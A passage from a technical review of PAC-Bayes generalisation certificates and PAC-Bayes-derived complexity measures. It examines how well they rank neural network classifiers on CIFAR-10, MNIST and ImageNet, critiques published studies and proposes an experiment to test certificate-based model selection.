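The other 18 pairs compare networks on the same dataset, three on MNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10, and the certificates order all of them correctly. However, for each network and prior, Picard-Weibel and colleagues kept only the training objective with the lowest certificate. This was reasonable for comparing the tightness of two kinds of bound, which was their purpose, but a study of ranking also needs the comparisons it removes, because the certificates do worst on those.

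### Twenty-four networks on CIFAR-10

The full CIFAR-10 results in *Tighter Risk Certificates* cover networks with 9, 13 and 15 layers, priors learned on 50% or 70% of the data, and four training objectives. That makes 24 stochastic networks with the same task and test images. The four with 9 layers and a prior learned on half of the data are typical:

| Training objective | Empirical error | Complexity term | Certificate | Test error |
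|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root form | 25.1% | 3.9 points | 29.0% | 25.4% |
| Quadratic form | 24.3% | 6.1 points | 30.3% | 24.5% |
| λ form | 21.1% | 16.2 points | 37.3% | 23.1% |
| KL weight of 0.1 | 9.3% | 77.1 points | 86.3% | 22.0% |

In all six combinations of depth and prior, the certificates rank the objectives in exactly the reverse of their order by held-out error, so all 36 pairs are wrong and the Kendall correlation is −1 each time. The empirical error alone ranks all 36 pairs correctly.

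The test errors of neighbouring objectives sometimes differ by less than 0.4 points, which is the standard error for a 20% error rate on 10,000 test images. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. In every combination, the objective with the highest certificate had a lower test error than the one with the lowest certificate, by 0.6 to 3.4 points.

The complexity term contains information about overfitting. In the table, the test error exceeds the empirical error by 0.3, 0.2, 2.0 and 12.7 points, and the complexity term is largest where this gap is largest. But it is always at least six times the gap. Weakening the penalty on the KL divergence let the network learn more from the certification examples. Most of the resulting drop in empirical error was overfitting, but the test error also fell by a few points. The complexity term adds far more to the certificate than the overfitting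 warrants, which hides this improvement.

Certificates rank classifiers much better when the objective stays fixed and only the depth and prior change. They order all 15 pairs correctly for each of the three PAC-Bayes objectives, and 13 of 15 for the fourth objective. With the square-root objective, for example, the empirical error varies by almost ten points across the six combinations of depth and prior, while the complexity term varies by less than three, so the order comes from the empirical error.

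Pooling all the networks gives these results:

| Ranking by | Kendall, all 24 networks | Kendall, 18 networks with PAC-Bayes objectives | Test error of the network chosen from all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 0.26 | 0.56 | 14.8% |
| Empirical error | 0.59 | 0.92 | 15.1% |

The best of the 24 networks had a test error of 14.1%. Choosing by certificate gives a network with 14.8%, slightly better than choosing by empirical error, even though the certificate ranks the whole set worse. The network with the lowest empirical error, 7.7%, has 13 layers and was trained with the reduced KL weight. Overfitting explains much of that low figure, and the network's certificate of 58.6% keeps it from being chosen. Among the 18 networks trained without the reduced weight, choosing by empirical error finds the best, with a test error of 14.4%, while choosing by certificate still gives 14.8%. The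 complexity term therefore protects against choosing badly overfitted networks but makes the certificate somewhat worse at distinguishing between the others.

The MNIST results are similar but less extreme. Comparing the four objectives within each combination of architecture and prior type (two of each) gives 24 pairs. The certificates order 7 of these correctly and 16 wrongly, and the remaining pair ties in test error. The empirical error orders 22 correctly.

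### Choosing settings by certificate

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion from a different experiment in the same paper. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST more than 600 times with the quadratic objective and a learned prior, varying the width of the prior, the dropout rate, and the learning rates and momentum for the prior and the posterior. They plotted the certificates against the stochastic networks' test errors and reported a clear positive correlation, but gave no coefficient. The relation was weaker for the fixed network at the posterior's mean, which the certificate doesn't cover. A smaller experiment with fully connected networks of various widths and depths showed a linear trend.

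These runs are all on one dataset, as model selection requires, but two features of the design favour a high correlation. All the runs used the same objective, so they don't include the kind of comparison that reversed the order on CIFAR-10. The researchers also used only 10% of the training images, to spread the test errors over a wider range. As with classifier D above, a wide range can produce a strong trend even if the order among the best runs is poor. The scatter was smaller among the runs with low errors, which is encouraging, but the plot has no correlation coefficient, so it's unclear how well the certificate separates them.

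After this experiment, they chose the settings for all their stochastic networks by certificate, without a validation set. For the objective from the Bayesian literature, they had tried KL weights from 0.00001 to 0.1, and the heaviest penalty, 0.1, always gave the lowest certificate. They acknowledge that other settings sometimes gave a lower test error for this objective, but with much looser certificates. For ordinary networks, they chose the settings using held-out images, 4% of the MNIST training set and 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set. They did not choose settings for the same stochastic networks both ways, so the experiment can't show whether the certificate is as good a guide as a validation set.

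In *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report a "similarly strong relationship" between certificates and test errors, again without a coefficient. One can be calculated for each dataset from their results, but only across six different shares of prior data. The Kendall correlation is 1.0 on MNIST, 0.73 on Spambase, 0.41 on Bioresponse and 0.30 on Mammography. With six classifiers, values of 0.3 or 0.4 would often arise by chance, since the standard deviation of the Kendall correlation is about 0.35 when certificates and test errors are unrelated.

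The values are low on the smaller datasets partly because the certification set shrinks as the prior's share grows, which can raise the certificate even if the classifier is no worse. A test-set bound has the same problem if the test sets differ in size. Still, the wrong order made little difference to test error here. On Bioresponse, the share with the lowest certificate had a test error only 0.3 points above the 90% share's, well within the noise of the test.

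### Where a correlation of 0.99 came from

The highest published correlation on a single large dataset comes from a different kind of bound, which uses no prior or posterior. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) computes bounds for 30 unmodified pretrained ImageNet networks with up to 645 million weights. It divides the space of images into 200 regions. Its general bound adds an uncertainty term to the training error that depends on how the images are spread over the regions and on the network's true error rate in each.

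The true local error rates are unknown, so Than and Phan also give a version that replaces each of them with its largest possible value. These are the correlations with test error that they report:

| Quantity | Correlation with test error |
|---|---|
| Training error | 0.790 |
| Computable bound | 0.790 |
| Uncertainty term, estimated on training images | 0.793 |
| Uncertainty term, estimated on validation images | 0.992 |
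| General bound | 0.989 |

The first two values are equal because the computable bound adds the same amount to every network's training error. With randomly chosen regions, that amount is 36.65 percentage points. The network with the lowest bound is therefore the one with the lowest training error, a vision transformer with a test error of 20.3%. Eighteen of the other 29 networks have a lower test error, and the lowest is 11.8%.

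The uncertainty term rises from 0.793 to 0.992 only when the local error rates come from labelled validation images. The term consists mainly of a weighted sum of those rates. If all regions held equally many images, this sum would be a fixed multiple of the overall validation error. For the six networks that Than and Phan detail, the sum is between 10 and 12 times the test error. The reported test errors also appear to come from the validation images, since Than and Phan call the same kind of figure a validation error in their introduction. The 0.992 therefore comes mostly from comparing the validation error with a reweighted copy of itself. The general bound's 0.989 appears to rest on the same validation data.

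The term has almost the same correlation as the training error when it is estimated on the training images, so dividing the images into regions added very little. If labelled validation images are available, counting the errors on them is simpler and at least as informative.

Contrary to the theorem, a bound that adds the same amount to every network's training error also can't be valid for all trained networks. A classifier that stores the training labels and mislabels every other image has zero training error and a risk close to 100%, but the computable bound would be about 37%. The proof wrongly treats the trained network as fixed when it averages over samples. Using a PAC-Bayes prior that depends on the sample is the same mistake. To be valid and informative for such flexible models, a bound based on training error needs a term that is larger for a network that has memorised its data.

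### What the recent studies add

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test the ranking within a single dataset, and even fewer do so on a small one. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* (2025) examines recommender models on three large datasets of films and songs. Models with lower bounds generally made better recommendations, judged by how highly they ranked the items users had chosen. However, with samples this large, the complexity term can do little to distort the order.

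*A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) reports a less favourable result for weighted majority votes on 12 tasks. The method can use several families of distributions over the weights, and the researchers chose the family with the lowest bound for each task. With the Dirichlet family, the test error was generally similar to that of the best competing methods. On some tasks, however, another family had a lower bound, so the procedure chose that family and produced a less accurate vote.

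The selection test by Lamb and colleagues is the most relevant to the small-data question, and its results are mixed. On OpenAI Moderation, the version with the lowest certificate was the best of the nine, but on Egida its test error was five points higher than the best version's 15.3%. Nine versions are too few to estimate a correlation with any confidence.

### An experiment that could settle it

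A convincing test needs a small sample for training and certification and a large one for measuring the risk. Both can come from a big dataset if the researchers pretend that most of its labels are unavailable. The procedure could be:

1. Draw 1,000 labelled examples and set aside another 50,000 to measure the risk. At an error rate of 10%, the standard error is then 0.13 points.
2. Divide the 1,000 into a prior set and a certification set of 500 each, and keep this division for every classifier.
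3. Train 100 stochastic classifiers that differ in architecture, learning rate, training objective and weight on the KL divergence.
4. Record each classifier's certificate, its empirical error on the certification set, and the error on that set of the network at the centre of its prior.
5. Train each configuration again on 900 of the examples and count its errors on the other 100.
6. Rank the configurations by each of these four numbers. Compare every ranking with the measured risks, using the Kendall correlation and the cost of the choice.
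7. Repeat everything on 50 fresh samples, because classifiers trained on the same sample share its luck.

The Kendall correlation between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.07 with 100 classifiers, compared with 0.35 with six. The researchers should also calculate the correlation separately within groups of classifiers that differ in only one setting, because the CIFAR-10 results show that a pooled figure can hide a perfect ranking of architectures and a reversed ranking of objectives.

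If the certificate ranks classifiers no better than the empirical error does, the complexity term doesn't improve the ranking. If it ranks them no better than the error of the prior's central network, the certification set is serving as a validation set. If it ranks them no better than the error on the 100 validation examples, a practitioner who only wants the best model has no reason to compute it.

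The certificate could plausibly do better than validation in the last comparison. At an error rate of 10%, an estimate from 100 validation examples has a standard error of 3 points, so it often can't separate classifiers whose risks differ by one or two points. The models scored on validation data are also trained on slightly less data. To compare the two methods fairly, the researchers would have to retrain the chosen configuration on all 1,000 examples and then measure its risk.

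The experiment should include data with many wrong labels. Weak KL penalties lowered the test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they may raise it on such data. The objectives with the lowest certificates might then also have the lowest risk.

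## Complexity measures taken from PAC-Bayes and their record as predictors

Certifying thousands of networks would mean training a posterior for each one and drawing many samples from it. The largest studies of what predicts test error avoid this by computing only the complexity term of a PAC-Bayes bound for ordinary trained networks and using it as a "complexity measure". Such a measure has to be lower for networks that generalise better, but unlike a certificate it does not have to bound the risk. Only experiments can show whether it is lower for those networks.

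### From the KL divergence to flatness

Suppose the prior and the posterior both put Gaussian noise of the same width σ on every weight. The noise terms in the KL formula then cancel, and only the distance between the two centres remains. With the prior's centre at zero and the posterior's at the trained weights w,

KL(Q||P) = ‖w‖²/(2σ²),

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, set σ to the largest noise at which the average training error stays at or below 10%. They then put the KL divergence into a square-root form of the bound. This limits the noisy network's risk to its training error plus √(μ/n), where

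μ = ‖w‖²/(4σ²) + ln(n/δ) + 10.

The 10 allows for a search over up to 20,000 values of σ, since ln 20,000 is about 9.9. The number μ is their PAC-Bayes measure.

For example, suppose a network has ‖w‖² = 2,000, tolerates noise of σ = 0.05 and was trained on 50,000 images. Its μ is about 200,000, so √(μ/n) is 2 and the upper limit on its risk is more than 200%. A second network with equally large weights tolerates σ = 0.1, so its μ is about 50,000, which still gives a limit above 100%. Neither limit guarantees anything about the risk, but the second network's μ is a quarter of the first's, so the second network is predicted to have the lower test error.

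The tolerated noise reflects how flat the loss is around the trained weights. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, give the standard expansion for small σ:

average loss with noise ≈ loss without noise + (σ²/2) · tr(H).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and its trace tr(H) adds up the curvature over all weights. If the loss without noise is close to zero and the noise is allowed to raise it to t, then σ² is about 2t/tr(H), and the first term of μ becomes ‖w‖² · tr(H)/(8t). The measure is therefore low for networks with small weights in a flat region. The formula is approximate because the tolerated noise may be large and because Jiang and colleagues limited the error rate, not the loss.

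A worst-case version, called sharpness, replaces σ with the largest α for which no change of up to α in each weight raises the training error above 10%. Gradient ascent searches for the most harmful change. The resulting bound is always looser than the one with average noise.

### More than 10,000 networks

Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 complexity measures. They varied seven hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) over three values each, giving 2,187 configurations on CIFAR-10. Five repetitions and a further run on SVHN (a set of house-number photographs) brought the total above 10,000 networks.

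Training stopped when the cross-entropy reached 0.01, and networks that never reached it were discarded. Nearly all the rest classified over 99% of the training images correctly, so training error was of little use for ranking them. The measures were meant to predict the generalisation gap, which is the test error minus the training error. Here the gap is almost the same as the test error because the training error is so small.

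An ordinary Kendall correlation over all the networks can be misleading. A measure that knew only a network's depth and guessed otherwise would score 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared networks that differed in a single hyperparameter, averaged the Kendall correlations for that hyperparameter, and then averaged over all seven. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this test. These are the scores for the two measures with the prior's centre at zero:

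| Hyperparameter varied | PAC-Bayes measure | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Depth | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Batch size | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Optimiser | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Dropout (switching off random units in training) | −0.08 | −0.36 |
| Width | −0.09 | 0.19 |
| Average | 0.360 | 0.398 |

Ignoring ties, a score of 0.360 means that the measure orders about 68% of pairs correctly, and 0.398 means about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. Jiang and colleagues also ranked the networks by their true gaps plus random noise. These noisy gaps scored 0.487 when the noise had a standard deviation of two percentage points, and 0.256 when it had a standard deviation of five. At a test error of 20%, an estimate from about 400 held-out images has a standard error of two points, and one from about 64 images has a standard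 error of five. The two measures, computed from the whole training set, therefore rank networks about as well as a test set of between 64 and 400 images.

The weight norm contributed little to these scores. The tolerated noise alone scored 0.346 in the average case and 0.406 in the worst case. The best measure in the study was the worst-case tolerance with each weight's change scaled to the weight's size, which scored 0.516. Other families of measures did badly. The number of parameters scored −0.154, and a bound based on the layers' spectral norms (how much each layer can stretch its input) scored −0.434.

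A change that tightens a PAC-Bayes bound can also make its complexity term a worse predictor. Dziugaite and Roy found that moving the prior's centre from zero to the random initialisation makes bounds much tighter, but the same move cut the PAC-Bayes measure's predictive score from 0.360 to 0.066. The worst-case bound is likewise looser than the average-case one but predicts slightly better.

### Failures behind the average

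In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) objected to judging measures by their average performance, because someone choosing a network's width gets no benefit from a measure that works well for learning rates. They judged each measure by its worst setting, counting how often it wrongly predicted whether a change would raise or lower the test error. Some measures did well on average, but every measure failed completely in at least one setting. The table above shows signs of this problem, with the sharpness measure wrong in about two thirds of comparisons for dropout.

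*Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found* (Gastpar et al., 2023) proves that, if the model is flexible enough, no bound computed only from the training set and the learned classifier can be close to the true risk for every data distribution and learning algorithm. The earlier student-ID example shows why. A learner stores a table that fits the sample perfectly. In one case the table is also right about all the other students, and in another their birthdays are random. The sample and the table are the same in both cases, so the bound is too. It must be at least 25% to hold when the birthdays are random, which is at least 25 points too high when the table is right about everyone.

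Making the bound also depend on the learning algorithm helps only partly. Gastpar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm learns some distributions well, no bound for it can be tight on all distributions. A useful bound therefore needs assumptions about the data. Held-out labels avoid the difficulty in the example because they would differ between the two worlds.

An earlier criticism concerns how the bounds change with sample size. In *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (2019), Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter trained networks on larger and larger subsets of MNIST. Test error fell, but the distance of the weights from their initial values grew, and so did several published bounds based on weight norms. Such a bound has the sample size n in its denominator, but it still increases if its numerator grows faster than n. They also constructed a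 problem on which gradient descent finds an accurate classifier, but any bound that holds uniformly over the classifiers gradient descent is likely to find is close to 100%.

### Stress tests

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that most measures computed from trained weights are fragile, meaning that small changes in training alter them greatly while test error barely moves. They tested the PAC-Bayes measure with its centre at zero in several ways, reporting it as √(μ/n):

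- **Wrong labels.** They replaced a growing share of 10,000 training labels with wrong ones. With the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.01, the measure rose from about 3.6 to 4.7. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, it stayed between 12 and 13. Changing the optimiser therefore affected the measure far more than corrupting the labels did.
- **Harder data.** The measure was almost the same for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although their test errors are very different.
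- **Longer training.** After the network had fitted every training image, the measure kept rising with Adam but stayed flat with SGD. Test error was similar.

As bounds on the error rate, all these values are far above 100%.

In another test, Zhang and Louis changed the weights without changing the classifier. In some networks with normalisation layers, multiplying all the trained weights by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. They proved that a suitable schedule of growing learning rates produces the same classifier at every step as ordinary training, but with ever larger weights. The PAC-Bayes measures grew by many orders of magnitude.

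The formula for μ does not fully explain this growth. If all the weights become ten times larger, the network should tolerate ten times as much noise, and the ratio ‖w‖²/σ² should stay the same. The growth may have occurred because Zhang and Louis froze the last layer. If noise is also added to that layer, its fixed weights limit σ while ‖w‖² keeps rising.

Zhang and Louis also measured fragility across two datasets, three architectures, seven learning rates and two optimisers. Among runs whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other, the PAC-Bayes measure typically differed by a factor of 1.7. The factor was 2.6 when the prior was centred at the initialisation, but only 1.09 for a version that scales the noise to each weight. As they acknowledge, stability alone is little evidence that a measure predicts test error. The number of parameters is perfectly stable, but ranking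 networks by it did worse than guessing in the study by Jiang and colleagues.

### A bound on functions instead of weights

Zhang and Louis contrast these measures with a PAC-Bayes bound that Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Ard Louis published in 2020. Its prior is the distribution over functions that a network with random weights computes. Let P(C) be the prior probability of all functions that label the whole training set correctly. The posterior is the prior restricted to those functions, so the KL divergence is ln(1/P(C)). For one function drawn from the posterior, the risk ε satisfies

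−ln(1 − ε) < [ln(1/P(C)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)]/(n − 1),

with probability at least 1 − δ over samples and 1 − γ over the draw. For example, if P(C) is e^(−1000), n is 10,000 and both failure probabilities are 0.025, the bound is 9.7%.

This bound gave the right order for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, rose with the share of wrong labels, and fell with sample size at about the same rate as the test error. Zhang and Louis also shuffled the pixels of MNIST images:

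| Network | Pixels | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Original | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected | Same shuffle for all images | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected | Independent random shuffles | 49–50% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Original | 1.4–2.5% | 10.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Same shuffle for all images | 4.1–6.0% | 17.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Independent random shuffles | 44–46% | 50.4% |

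A fully connected network treats all pixel positions alike, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way does not make its task harder. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 relies on neighbouring pixels, so the shuffle raises both its error and its PAC-Bayes bound.

The bound is stable under changes in training because it depends only on the architecture and the data. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, it would give the same value for any two networks that differ only in learning rate, batch size, optimiser or weight decay, so it cannot help to choose between them. The computed values are also not strictly guaranteed bounds, because nobody can calculate P(C) exactly for a real network. The method approximates it with a Gaussian process, the limit of an infinitely wide network.

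### Evidence in favour of sharpness

Cheng and colleagues asked whether sharpness and complexity predict the gap better as two separate numbers. They tested all 16 pairings of four sharpness measures with four complexity measures on 12 groups of 24 to 58 well-trained networks. If one network was lower than another on both measures, they predicted that it would have the smaller gap. They counted how often this prediction was wrong, compared with 50% of the time for guessing.

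The table shows part of the results for networks trained with SGD. "Local" sharpness is the trace of the Hessian, with each weight's curvature scaled to the weight's size. "Wide" sharpness is the average rise in loss when noise is added to each weight with a standard deviation of half the weight's size. "Output size" is the overall magnitude of the network's raw outputs on a fixed set of inputs.

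| Networks | Weight norm, local sharpness | Weight norm, wide sharpness | Output size, wide sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-18 without normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 49.5% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Four architectures pooled | 65.6% | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| WideResNet without normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 51.0% | 40.0% | 31.3% |

Wide sharpness is a much better predictor than local curvature in several settings, and output size is still reliable when architectures are mixed. No pair of measures predicted well for the WideResNet without normalisation.

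Half of the error rates in the table are far below the roughly 32% that corresponds to the PAC-Bayes score of 0.360, but this test is easier because it skips every comparison in which one network is flatter and the other is simpler. Predicting those cases with a single number requires weighing one factor against the other. Cheng and colleagues also predicted the gap in cross-entropy loss, not in error rate. Doubling a network's raw outputs changes none of its predictions, but it usually raises the loss on images that the network confidently misclassifies. Output size may therefore succeed partly because it predicts overconfidence rather than mistakes.

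Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, report that a different summary of the Hessian predicts the gap well on its own. They divide its eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along its main directions, by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The Rényi entropy of order α is

ln(Σ pᵢ^α)/(1 − α),

and the sharpness is minus this number. Four equal eigenvalues have an entropy of 1.39. If one of the four has 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the entropy at α = 0.5 is only 0.50, so the sharpness is higher. Multiplying all the eigenvalues by ten changes nothing. For a single layer, the measure therefore avoids the rescaling problem of ordinary sharpness.

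Zhang and colleagues trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, varying the learning rate, optimiser and weight decay. Rényi sharpness had a higher Kendall correlation with the loss gap than older measures, including a PAC-Bayes flatness measure from Jiang and colleagues. However, they plotted results for the value of its parameter α that gave the highest correlation, which they could identify only after measuring the gaps. This favours their measure, although they also searched over a parameter for two of its rivals. They defend this choice by reporting that the shape of the eigenvalue distribution correctly predicted whether the best α was above or below 1 in 1,451 of 1,630 cases.

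They also used an approximation of Rényi sharpness as a training penalty. A ResNet-56 trained this way reached 75.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 74.9% for a standard method that penalises sharpness and 72.6% for SGD. These results are weaker evidence that the measure can rank trained networks. As Cheng and colleagues point out, a penalty can improve training without being a reliable predictor across many models, as is the case with weight decay.

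### How much of this applies to certificates

The bound holds for every posterior, so none of these findings invalidates a certificate. They matter more for ranking, especially with data-free priors, where the KL divergence makes up most of the certificate. A factor of 1.7 in √(μ/n) corresponds to a factor of almost three in the divergence. If the divergence behind Dziugaite and Roy's 16.1% certificate were that much larger, with the same empirical error, the certificate would be about 31%. Variation of this size between equally accurate networks would hide differences of a few points in test error.

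Real certificates probably vary less than this. Their posteriors have a separate noise level for each weight, and training keeps the divergence low. The certificate also includes the noisy classifier's actual error, whereas Jiang and colleagues fixed that error at about 10% for every network. They thought optimising the bound for each network, as Dziugaite and Roy did, might give a stronger correlation, but they had too many networks to try it. Their results also concern the test error of networks without noise, which a certificate for a noisy classifier does not cover.

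Zhang and Louis examined one kind of actual certificate, the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues. As the training set grew, the KL divergence stayed almost constant, while the compressed network's training error rose towards its test error. They count this as a failure, because the complexity term does not reflect how hard the data are. A nearly constant divergence is still an advantage for a certificate, because the bound divides it by the number of training examples, so it adds less as the training set grows. But it also means that the bound follows the test error because of the training error, not the complexity term.

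With a learned prior, the fragility of the KL term has little effect on the certificate. Tripling the KL divergence would raise the convolutional MNIST network's 1.55% certificate by less than 0.1 percentage points.
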